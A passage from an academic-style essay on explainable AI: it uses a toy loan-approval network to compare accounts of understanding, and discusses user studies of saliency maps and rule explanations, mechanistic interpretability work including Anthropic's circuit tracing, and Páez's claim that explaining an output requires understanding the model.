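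Páez is more convincing about what such inferences leave out. Many counterfactual methods change one input and hold the others fixed, though in reality the inputs depend on one another. Suppose our applicant gets a pay rise and declares all of it. Both her figures go up by 0.1, the gap stays at 0.7, and the network rejects her again. She could answer every question about the network correctly and still be wrong about her own prospects if she forgot that a rise changes both figures. A decision tree that only imitates the lender's network does not include this link between the figures. Páez wants surrogate models that are "causal enough" for their users, but he leaves open what these would look like.

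### Abilities and their tests

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) wanted a notion of understanding that lawyers, psychologists and engineers could share and that experiments could measure. They found that philosophy, psychology, education research and the study of human error at work all describe understanding in terms of abilities, though not always the same ones. They grouped these abilities into six clusters: recognising, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing.

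The table below applies them to the lender's network. The row on what-if questions comes from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski.

| Ability | What the person can do | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Read what an output means | Say what a score of 0.3 means for the applicant |
| Assess | Find faults in an output or in the whole model | Compare this network with one that rejects everybody with a low taxed income, and say which one penalises the poor |
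| Predict | Say what the model will do with a new input | Say whether it will approve an applicant with 0.7 and 0.1 |
| Answer what-if questions | Say what would have happened had something been different | Say what the score for 0.9 and 0.2 would be if h1 were stuck at zero |
| Intervene | Work back from a wanted result to a change that produces it | Say how far her taxed income must rise, or alter the network so that it accepts gaps of up to 0.6 |
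| Explain | Give reasons in their own words and answer follow-up questions | Tell her why she was rejected, and why someone with 0.3 and 0.2 was not |
| Design | Specify parts that would do the job | Choose weights by hand for a network that scores the gap |

Answering a what-if question about the inputs only takes another prediction, because the network processes an imaginary applicant exactly as it does a real one. A what-if question about h1 is harder because the answer depends on the network's internal workings. Intervening is also usually harder than predicting. Speith and colleagues point out that people can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, whereas changing its behaviour typically requires knowing which variables to change. They don't count training a neural network as designing it, because the engineer who trains it never specifies how it works.

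They arrange the clusters in a pyramid, from recognising at the bottom to designing at the top, but the order is loose. For example, a developer may be able to explain how a program ranks job applicants without knowing enough about the job to tell whether a ranking is sensible. Not everybody should aim for the top. In their example, a rejected candidate called April needs to assess whether the program treated her unfairly. An auditor has to assess the program's record and predict whether it will stay fair, and a developer who finds it unfair must be able to change it.

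*In Terms of Explainability* adopts this proposal as a formal condition, under which a member of a target group understands something if and only if they have "one or several" of the abilities. This condition is too weak. A hiring manager who can read that April came tenth would count as understanding the ranking, although Speith and colleagues say that recognising an output takes no insight into how the system works. They claimed only that a person who understands typically has some of these abilities, and that having them to a higher degree means understanding more. Almost everyone meets the formal condition, which is also the problem with Khalifa's minimal understanding.

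### Saliency maps and the prediction of errors

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that counted for or against a network's classification. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether such maps help people predict what a network will do. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would report a cat in each of seven photographs and a horse in each of seven others. Before each answer, participants studied 12 similar photographs along with the network's results. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, but never for the photograph they had to predict. Participants earned a bonus of 50 pence for each correct answer.

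People who saw the maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, and the others 55.1 per cent. The difference is less than one extra correct answer per 14 photographs. If the maps had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 4.5 per cent of such experiments. Showing people the network's numerical scores had no significant effect.

Even 60.7 per cent is below the 71 per cent that a person would have scored by answering "yes" every time, because the network reported the animal, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants did not know this proportion, but the network had also reported the animal in nine of every 12 examples they studied.

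Participants predicted the network's output well when it was right (79.4 per cent) and poorly when it was wrong, foreseeing 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses. Alqaraawi and colleagues give 49.2 and 43.8 per cent in their conclusion, possibly because those figures cover only the people who saw maps. If so, the maps helped mainly with misses, raising the share that participants foresaw from about 30 to 44 per cent. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment was not designed to compare kinds of error.

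The maps had a much larger effect on what people said about the network. Participants named features they thought it was sensitive to, and Alqaraawi and colleagues counted how many were the kind a map can highlight, such as ears or legs. These made up 83.9 per cent of the features named with maps and 54.6 per cent without. So people learned which parts of an image the network responded to, but could do little with the information.

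This is partly because a map shows where the network responded but not what it responded to, as in Buijsman's example of the shovel. Maps also can't highlight brightness or contrast, which are properties of the whole image, and they don't show how far the score would fall if a feature were missing.

These participants gained some understanding by Peter Lipton's account, because they learned something about what caused the outputs, but very little by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard. The experiment covers one network, one way of making maps and two kinds of animal, in sessions of at most 40 minutes. LIME did much better in the experiment with huskies and snow, but the classifier there had only two labels and one obvious fault.

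### Rules and examples

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, used a fictitious program that advises people with type 1 diabetes on their insulin. They asked healthy people to imagine having the disease. The program's advice to take more or less insulin than usual depended on six factors, including sleep, exercise and alcohol. Three others, such as mood, had no effect.

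One group received rules, such as "the program advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30." Another group received examples, such as a similar day when the same advice had proved right and a hotter day when different advice had proved right. A control group received only the advice. In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations, then predicted the advice for 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it each time.

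The rules made people significantly better at naming the deciding factor, but the examples did not. Neither made them significantly better at predicting the advice. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The task may also have been too intuitive, since people given no explanation named the right factor nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three factors shown.

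This result bears on the dispute between Páez and Erasmus and colleagues. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote both the program's rules and the explanations, so every explanation was true, and the participants' trouble with prediction can't have come from an unfaithful surrogate. Participants had a short, true account of each decision and could often repeat its main point, which is enough for what Khalifa calls minimal understanding. They still could not do what Grimm or Kuorikoski would expect of someone who understands the program. Erasmus and colleagues can cite this as a case in which the explanations were fine and only understanding was lacking.

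Páez uses the experiment to support global surrogates over local explanations, citing it as a comparison of global methods in which rules without counterfactuals did better than counterfactuals alone. In fact, both kinds of explanation concerned single decisions, and both contrasted the advice with an alternative, so the rules contained counterfactual information too. The experiment does support Páez's doubts about local explanations, but it gives no evidence that a decision tree for the whole program would have worked better, because no participant received one. Van der Waa and colleagues do suspect that the narrow focus on single decisions was the problem. Participants told them that they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held.

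Páez also relies on a 2009 experiment by Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami. On his reading, decision rules gave better understanding than counterfactuals. Buijsman concludes from this kind of evidence that a counterfactual helps only if it suggests a reasonable generalisation. A counterfactual about the lender's network can suggest a bad one. If our applicant learns that a taxed income of 0.5 would have got her approved, she may infer that the network rejects people with low taxed incomes, yet it approves an applicant with 0.3 and 0.2.

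### How often researchers tested their methods

Experiments like these were uncommon. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, examined 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found user studies in 36 (31 per cent). Of 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on people, and seven compared it with another. The user studies mostly found that counterfactuals were better than no explanation, which doesn't help an engineer choose among the methods.

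Keane and colleagues found little evidence for two assumptions that designers of these methods generally make, that a good alternative is close to the original case and that it changes few features. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but nobody can picture it. In experiments at the University of Ulm, people rated explanations that changed two or three features well above those that changed one. Our applicant might therefore prefer the alternative with 0.8 and 0.3 to the one that changes only her tax record. But the ratings measure preference, and she might still find it easier to act on the single change.

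The survey covers one family of methods up to 2021, so it can't show how much testing goes on now. Some later work studies decisions instead of predictions. The benefit of explanations depended on the task in the 2025 reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, as it had in the earlier experiments.

The image classifier and the insulin program had two possible answers per question, so an examiner could mark each prediction right or wrong. Predictions about a language model are harder to mark, because it can answer a question in many ways and may word its answer differently next time. The examiner has to decide which answers count as the same before anyone can predict them. Results from the classifier and the insulin program are weak evidence of how well people would predict a language model.

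### When people only feel that they understand

In the insulin experiment, van der Waa and colleagues also asked participants how well they understood the program. People who received rules rated their understanding significantly higher than people who received no explanation, but were not significantly better at predicting the program's advice. Across all participants, the correlation between self-rated understanding and correct prediction was practically zero (−0.007). The correlation with naming the right factor was 0.19, which could easily have been due to chance.

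As a group, the people with rules had learned to name the deciding factor, so they were not completely deceived. But a participant's own rating gave no useful information about how much that participant had learned. This strongly supports Trout, though the sample was small, and it counts against Demichelis's view that a person's sense of having understood is the only possible evidence of their understanding.

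In a second experiment, with 45 other people, the program now gave wrong advice a third of the time, and participants learned from feedback that it made mistakes. Those who received rules or examples followed its advice more often than those who received neither, including when the advice was wrong, and they did not make significantly more correct decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected examples to be persuasive, but had thought rules were too dry to be.

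In a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, described by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people trying to detect deceptive reviews trusted the machine's predictions more when words in the review were highlighted, even if the words were chosen at random. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' own experiment, however, saliency maps did not make people more confident. In work by Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker, people thought less of a program that judged the mood of their writing after they had used it and realised that it weighed single words and ignored the context.

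People also systematically overestimate how well they understand everyday objects. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 by asking people to produce the explanations they thought they had. But the owner of an AI system may profit from the error. Speith and colleagues note that when a company and the people it assesses have conflicting interests, the company has a reason to supply explanations that make people feel they understand. Speith and colleagues therefore rule out self-reports as a measure of understanding.

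### Passing without understanding

A person may also pass a test of ability for the wrong reasons, such as by parroting an explanation or making a lucky guess. Speith and colleagues argue that this isn't really explaining or predicting. They say a careful examiner can expose parroting by asking for the explanation in other words, and lucky guessing by asking for predictions about many altered cases.

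Which cases an examiner chooses matters more than how many. If the examiner picks 20 lender applicants at random, someone who always says "approved" will get about 15 right, and someone who believes the false rule about figures above 0.75 and below 0.25 will get 17 or 18. An applicant with 0.7 and 0.1 separates people who believe that rule from people who know about the gap, because only those who know about the gap will predict a rejection. An applicant with 0.2 and 0.9 helps identify people who think that only overstated incomes matter. The examiner therefore has to think of the plausible wrong accounts before choosing cases, much as Khalifa's inquirer compares rival explanations.

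Memory is harder to rule out. An employee who remembers hundreds of past decisions could predict each new one from the most similar old applicant and would rarely be wrong. One remedy is to ask what the network would decide if it were changed. If an engineer doubled the weight leading out of h1, an applicant with 0.6 and 0.3 would score 0.4 and be rejected, whereas every similar applicant the employee remembers was approved. Ylikoski might say that the employee understands less than someone who can also answer this question, since he allows any mental basis for an ability as long as the performance is correct. Strevens and Grimm would say that she had not grasped why the network decides as it does, however many applicants she got right.

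The clerk who has the network on her computer can predict every decision by typing in the figures, and can find out how to get a client approved by trying alternatives. She does very well by Páez's standard of successful use. Yet in 2019 he objected to trusting a model like an oracle, because past success may not last when conditions change. To keep both views, his standard would have to require success under changed conditions or without access to the model. The abilities account needs a similar restriction, because Speith and colleagues also worry about people who leave the thinking to a reliable tool.

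Krishnan raised a more basic objection, that abilities result from a model's interpretability but do not constitute it. Speith and colleagues largely concede this. Someone may understand a system without being able to put it into words, and they grant that their tests are only fallible proxies on a demanding philosophical account of understanding. They claim to offer a useful notion for XAI, not a definition of understanding. That seems enough for an experiment, since abilities can be good evidence of understanding even if they are not what understanding is, but it does not settle whether Khalifa, Grimm or Elgin is right about what understanding is.

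### Whose abilities count

A test that suits one group may be irrelevant to another. Alqaraawi's participants had technical training, and van der Waa's were healthy people pretending to be ill. Real patients might have done better because they know the disease, or worse because they have mistaken beliefs about it. Even among people with the same background, the right test depends on why they need to understand. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of reason: reflective agency, effective action, collective governance and epistemic value. It applies them to two invented cases, an energy technology discovered by AI and public investment decisions made with AI support, but does not test them on users.

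Ability tests are easiest to devise when the goal is effective action. A research group at Bielefeld University distinguishes "enabling", which concerns choosing or performing an action, from "comprehension", a reflective awareness that may lead to a broader conceptual picture of a phenomenon. A what-if test mostly measures enabling. A citizen who wants to know whether her town should rely on a model's advice needs more than the ability to predict that advice.

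The rejected applicant needs abilities of both sorts. Speith and colleagues discuss Kate Vredenburgh's idea of informed self-advocacy, which includes the ability to pursue one's goals within a system of rules and to hold decision-makers to account. To pursue her goals, the applicant has to predict the output of the lender's network and work out what to change. To hold the lender to account, she has to judge whether she was refused for a good reason, and she may need the lender to defend that reason.

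## Explaining the internal mechanisms of large models (2023–2026)

Páez disagrees with Erasmus and colleagues about whether a list of weights explains anything, but neither side had a readable account of what a large network does with its weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have since produced partial accounts, which they test by changing part of the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on vision models. The idea of a mechanistic explanation is older and comes from science and philosophy, where its best-known defenders are the new mechanists.

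### Curve detectors and the case for looking inside

Kästner and Crook base their argument on work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In this work, a feature is something a person can recognise, such as a curve, that part of a network has learned to respond to. A circuit is a group of connected units that together produce such a response. Circuits form during training rather than being designed.

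For each unit, Olah's team generated an image that activates it as strongly as possible, and sorted the units in the first five layers into families by what they responded to. Then they traced the connections back from the units that seemed to respond to curves. Units that respond to small striped patches feed units for short lines, which feed units for longer lines and rough curves, and these feed the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but the team could describe it in a few sentences. Lillicrap and Kording had not found a similarly short description of a whole network.

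The team also tested a rival explanation, that the units respond to particular curved objects, by drawing artificial curves with different fills and colours. The units responded to all of them. One member then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original. Speith and colleagues put this ability to design the parts at the top of their pyramid.

Kästner and Crook contrast this work with the usual practice in XAI, which they call divide and conquer. For each audience and situation, researchers choose a method that explains one narrow aspect of a model. Kästner and Crook accept that this often helps, for example when a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. But they argue that no number of these separate explanations can show how the system works as a whole. They say safety requires that knowledge because nobody can test a system on every input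 it may receive, and people need to know how its parts work together to predict what it will do in a new situation.

Their example is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the picture as a phone. A method that highlights the label doesn't show why CLIP relied on it. Researchers studying the network found units that respond to both images and text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict. A tester could have found the fault by sticking labels on objects, but knowing about these units makes that test easier to think of. The example gives less support to the claim about the whole system, since knowing about one kind of unit was enough.

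Kästner and Crook answer several objections:

- *Large models have too many parameters.* GPT-3 has 175 billion, but researchers look for patterns, which involve many parameters and often recur.
- *People may lack the concepts to describe what a network does.* Scientists regularly invent new concepts.
- *Neuroscientists still do not understand the brain.* Engineers know every connection in a network and can run any experiment on it.
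- *The research is too slow to keep up with new models.* Findings about one model may carry over to others. The delay could even be useful if regulators required some mechanistic explanation before companies deployed a risky system.

They concede that the work is expensive, that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high, and that it will not predict everything a model does in society. They also do not expect everyone to do it. They suggest that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply.

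### Tracing one answer in a language model

A unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has units, and so spreads each concept over many of them. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a way of dealing with this. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. It has five steps:

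1. They train a new set of units, which they call features, to reproduce what the model's own units contribute at each layer. The training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once, and each is more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million.
2. They run a prompt with the features in place of the original units, and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
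3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight that connects them.
4. They remove the features and connections that matter least. They then label the remaining features by reading passages of text that activate them, and group similar ones together.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

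The lender's network illustrates the third step. For the applicant with 0.9 and 0.2, x1 contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to h1, and x2 contributes 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, so h1 is 0.7. h1 then contributes −0.7 to the score, lowering it from 1 to 0.3. The other middle unit, h2, is inactive and does not appear in the diagram.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Their diagram of the model's computation contained both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut that bypassed it. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features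 with California features, found by running the same sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

In another case, the model continued a poem whose first line ended in "grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to settle on a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the likely last word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break.

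### What the experiments say about causes

The Texas experiment changes part of a large language model, as an engineer can change the lender's network by setting h1 to zero, so it counts against Páez's doubts about causes in the same way. On Woodward's theory, the Texas step helps to explain the answer. Páez's more plausible objection is that people who can see all the weights often cannot make sense of them. The experiment also meets this objection, though only for this one prompt, because Lindsey and colleagues could say in ordinary words what the part they changed stood for.

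Some of the tests are weaker than this one. To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value, which never happens in ordinary use because a feature's activity is normally zero or positive. They also point out that their procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they rely mainly on changes in the model's output. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

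### How much of a model the method reaches

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. Their published examples are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned a word, or their features may have missed it.

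Ameisen and colleagues also tested a smaller model with 18 layers. Without corrections, their best replacement model chose the same next word, or piece of a word, as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. The correction makes the two models agree exactly on the prompt under study, but it doesn't guarantee that they reach the output in the same way.

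Even a short prompt can produce a diagram with millions of connections. Removing the least important parts typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and the diagram then explains a fifth less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The diagrams in the published cases are much simpler because the researchers grouped the nodes by hand.

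The replacement model is a surrogate, so Rudin's objection that people cannot tell which of a surrogate's explanations are wrong applies to it too. But the Texas experiment tests a claim about an intermediate step, whereas a fidelity test of an ordinary surrogate only compares outputs.

Each diagram is also a local explanation. In the lender's network, the diagram for an applicant with 0.2 and 0.9 runs through h2 instead of h1, and neither diagram alone gives the rule that covers both applicants. Kästner and Crook's objection to explaining decisions one by one therefore also applies in part to Anthropic's work. Ameisen and colleagues studied the connections between features that hold across all prompts. These were often harder to interpret than the diagrams, because unrelated features interfere with one another, but they helped explain how the model adds small numbers. For safety, the untraced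 prompts matter at least as much as the traced ones, since a dangerous failure could easily be among them.

### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) go further than Kästner and Crook. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that a network that performs well on new inputs already contains an explanation of its behaviour that researchers can extract.

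Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument starts from compression. Someone recording a pendulum's positions can store the equation of its motion and its starting position instead of a long list, because the motion has structure. Training data have structure too, because they come from a world with regularities, and a network can handle new inputs only by learning some of that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. In their view, good explanations compress, but compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

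They distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match those the network computes.

Suppose an auditor says that the lender's network picks out the larger and smaller of two incomes, subtracts, and approves if the result is below 0.5. Her account gives the same decision as the network for every applicant. But for the applicant with 0.9 and 0.2, its intermediate values are 0.9 and 0.2, while the network's are 0.7 and 0. Her account is therefore behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. The distinction is useful because testing outputs could never reveal her mistake.

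The definition still depends on what counts as a close match. If an engineer rescales h1 without changing any decision, an account that gives 0.7 fails unless we agree to ignore the rescaling. A copy of all the weights would pass perfectly but would not help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be understandable as well as faithful, and they grant that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person asking. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Faithfulness is therefore well defined once someone has chosen the inputs and the measure of closeness.

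They nevertheless hold that each network has a single ur-explanation, and support this with Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not approximately true. They use the argument twice:

- A network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal states did not correspond to things in the world.
- A researcher's success in predicting the values at every layer would be a miracle if her explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

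Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that some networks memorise answers or rely on bundles of faulty rules of thumb, so the first claim holds only for some networks. The second claim gives a good reason to believe an explanation that passes such a test, but a rival explanation could pass it equally well.

They also define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. An explanation must be about the network itself rather than the product built around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, describe a chain of causes without gaps, and be falsifiable. By this standard, Anthropic's diagrams are incomplete, because nobody can interpret the corrections and the method does not explain why the model uses information from one word when processing another.

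The field has not agreed on this definition or any other. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers should help clarify the field's concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think the whole project depends on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, for which they offer no argument. Its weaker form holds that people can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of systems that contain such explanations. This would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could make clear to a human. Networks might then contain explanations that nobody can grasp. Erasmus and colleagues could accept this, but it would make understanding impossible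 on Khalifa's and Strevens's accounts.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods standard at the time. They found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because they had tested many spots without correcting for chance matches.

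*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. Saliency maps can still look sensible after a network's weights have been replaced with random numbers. Sparse autoencoders, closely related to Anthropic's method for finding features, have found apparently meaningful features in untrained language models.

The paper reports an experiment with BERT, an older language model. Researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to judge from the values in one layer whether a sentence expressed a positive or a negative opinion. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. The researchers then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

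p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

A small p means that random copies rarely do as well as the trained model, and with 100 copies it can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01. For opinions, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, and for parts of speech, only the middle layers were. Much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the numbers that represent the words, and it survives a pass through random layers. But a probe for the latitude and longitude of places clearly did better than the random copies in the last layers of another model.

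A further problem, which random copies can't solve, arises when a network has more than one way of producing an output. Suppose that an input X is 0 or 1, that two internal units A and B both copy it, and that the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. A researcher looking for the smallest part that reproduces the behaviour could find that A alone is enough, and another could find the same for B. Both accounts predict every output correctly, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour choosing between rival explanations by virtues such as simplicity, but that doesn't help here because the two accounts are equally simple.

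An intervention helps here, because setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1, whereas the account that mentions only B predicts 0. The researchers know which units to change in this example, but in a large network, redundant routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

The first of these problems is less serious for the Texas experiment than for a list of readable features, because an untrained network would not have answered "Austin", let alone changed its answer to "Sacramento". The second is more relevant. The model had a shortcut as well as a route through Texas, so a researcher who stopped after finding one would have had only part of the explanation.

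*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat explanations as surrogate models, state which questions about the network each one should answer, and report how uncertain the answers are. It cites Páez in support of this pragmatic approach but is stricter than he is, because it treats an explanation's performance as objective once a researcher has fixed the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error.

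The paper also describes a wider shift among researchers. Some doubt that anyone can recover the one true algorithm inside a network, so they have moved towards methods that they judge by their usefulness for a particular task. The paper shares this aim, but warns that a test of usefulness without a random control can also give false positives. A revised version cites 2026 research on models that reason in internal states instead of words. In those models, the states that were supposed to explain an answer often had not caused it.

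### Explanation, understanding or both

On Khalifa's account, Lindsey and colleagues have an explanation of the answer "Austin" and some understanding of it. A correct explanation must cite something that made a difference, and the Texas experiment shows that the Texas features affected the answer. The researchers also considered the rival explanation that the model had memorised the answer, and found evidence that a shortcut exists alongside the two-step route. For the poem, they similarly tested the rival explanation that the model improvises its rhymes. This is close to what Khalifa means by scientific explanatory evaluation, so they understand these outputs better than someone who has only heard the right explanation. But their grasp of the explanatory nexus is incomplete, and they may have no adequate explanation for the roughly three quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying insight.

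De Regt's account gives a less favourable result, because it requires the explanation to rest on an intelligible theory. Anyone who has seen the Dallas diagram can predict, without multiplying any weights, that replacing Texas with California will produce "Sacramento", much as one can recognise that a heated gas will press harder on the walls of its cylinder. However, the kinetic theory covers all gases, whereas the diagram covers one sentence. The diagram generalises to some extent, since the one for Oakland had the same shape, but when the researchers substituted features for places that were not American states, they sometimes had to make them much stronger to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues describe their field as "still in search of the right abstractions", which suggests that it does not yet have the kind of theory de Regt requires.

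De Regt also holds that intelligibility depends on the skills of the people who use a theory. Lindsey and colleagues say their software for exploring the full diagrams takes some time to learn, and they wrote their paper so that readers can follow it without the software. A reader who sees only the simplified drawing can also predict "Sacramento", but cannot tell what the simplification left out.

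## Understanding a model without explaining its outputs, and the reverse

Anyone who has studied the Dallas diagram can say roughly why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin", and may know nothing else about the model. Someone could also have a good general picture of a model but no explanation of a particular output. If both are possible, explaining outputs and understanding models are separate achievements. Páez argued in 2019 that the two cannot be fully separated. The lender's network is a good test of this claim, because anyone can work out what it does with every applicant.

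### A true account of one output

An applicant states an income of 0.3, but her tax record shows 0.1. The network gives her a score of 0.8 and approves her. When she asks why, the lender gives her the local formula, y = 1 − x1 + x2, where x1 is her stated income and x2 is her taxed income, and adds that a higher x2 raises the score. This is correct. With a taxed income of 0.2, she would have scored 0.9.

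The next year she states 0.3 again, but her tax record now shows 0.9. Based on what the lender told her, she expects an even better result, and the formula gives 1.6. The network gives her 0.4 and rejects her. Its highest possible score is 1, which she would have got if the two figures were equal. Once her taxed income exceeds her stated income, any further increase lowers her score.

The lender's account was true of her first application, but the lender didn't tell her that the formula holds only when the stated income is at least as high as the taxed income. With that warning, she would have known that the account didn't cover her second application. She would have avoided a confident mistake, but she still wouldn't have known how the network treats half of all possible applicants.

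The lender could have told her instead that her two figures were close together. This explanation is less precise, but it would have let her foresee the rejection. Both explanations of the approval are true, but she would have learned far more about the network from the less precise one.

Whether she understood her own approval depends on what understanding requires. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, sets out an account by the philosopher Alison Hills that suits this case. On Hills's account, a person understands why p if she correctly believes that q explains p and has six abilities. Four concern the explanation itself: following it, putting it in her own words, inferring p from q, and giving q when someone asks why p. The other two concern similar cases: saying what would follow if q were a little different, and explaining an outcome a little different from p.

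The applicant has these abilities for a taxed income of 0.2. She lacks them for 0.9, but 0.9 is hardly similar to 0.1. So by Hills's standard, she understands why the network approved her, although she understands very little about the network.

### Following a model without accounting for an output

A loan broker knows only the surrogate rule, "reject only if one input is above 0.75 and the other below 0.25", which agrees with the network on 87.5 per cent of inputs. A client applies with inputs of 0.95 and 0.4. The gap between them is 0.55 and the score is 0.45, so the network rejects him. The broker's rule implies that the network approved him, so she can't explain the rejection.

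Many of her correct predictions are not explanations either. When she tells another client that the network approved him because his figures did not meet the rule's condition for rejection, that reason applies equally to the client with 0.95 and 0.4. Her account of some rejections is better, because the network rejects everyone who meets that condition.

The applicant with the local formula makes an interesting comparison. If she wrongly takes the formula to hold for everybody, she also predicts the network's decision on 87.5 per cent of inputs, since she goes wrong only when the taxed income is higher by 0.5 or more. But the two people can do different things:

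| What the person believes | Fidelity | 0.3 and 0.1 (approved) | 0.3 and 0.9 (rejected) | 0.95 and 0.4 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The broker's rule | 87.5% | Predicts approval, with no score | Wrongly predicts approval | Wrongly predicts approval |
| y = 1 − x1 + x2 for everybody | 87.5% | Correct score, 0.8 | Impossible score, 1.6 | Correct score, 0.45 |
| The network approves if the figures differ by less than 0.5 | 100% | Correct, with the reason | Correct, with the reason | Correct, with the reason |

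The broker's failure to explain the output for one client doesn't show that she has no understanding of the network. She knows that very unequal figures lead to rejection, and most understanding has such gaps. A doctor who understands asthma may be unable to say why a particular patient had an attack last Tuesday. It would be different if the broker couldn't explain any output. Someone who knows only that the network has two middle units and a threshold has some information about it, but it is hard to see what he understands. So a person can understand a model without being able to explain a particular output, but it doesn't follow that she could understand it without being able to explain any.

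The reason she fails also matters. The doctor probably lacks facts about the patient's week and could explain the attack if she had them. The broker already has both of her client's figures, the only inputs the network uses, so the fault lies in her account.

### Páez's argument for dependence

Researchers in XAI often treat understanding an output and understanding a model as two projects. Páez denies that these are different kinds of understanding. His argument runs as follows:

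1. To understand why a model gave an output, a person must be able to say what it would have given in other circumstances.
2. Answering such questions takes some understanding of the larger system, as with the question about Krakatoa.
3. Understanding-why is therefore objectual understanding on a small scale, as Grimm had argued.
4. So understanding an output requires some objectual understanding of the model.

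The common view that truth matters more for understanding-why than for objectual understanding still suggests that they are two different kinds. Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to find out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but few people would say that the engineer cannot understand the collapse. His second example is an economist who explains a sudden rise in inflation with a model that cannot be literally true.

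The bridge is a weak example for his purpose. Newton's theory is almost exactly right about bridges, so Khalifa, who requires only approximate truth, can agree that the engineer understands. The broker's rule, however, is wrong about the client who is asking. The economist is a better example, but someone has to show that the model's falsehoods made no difference to the account of that rise in inflation.

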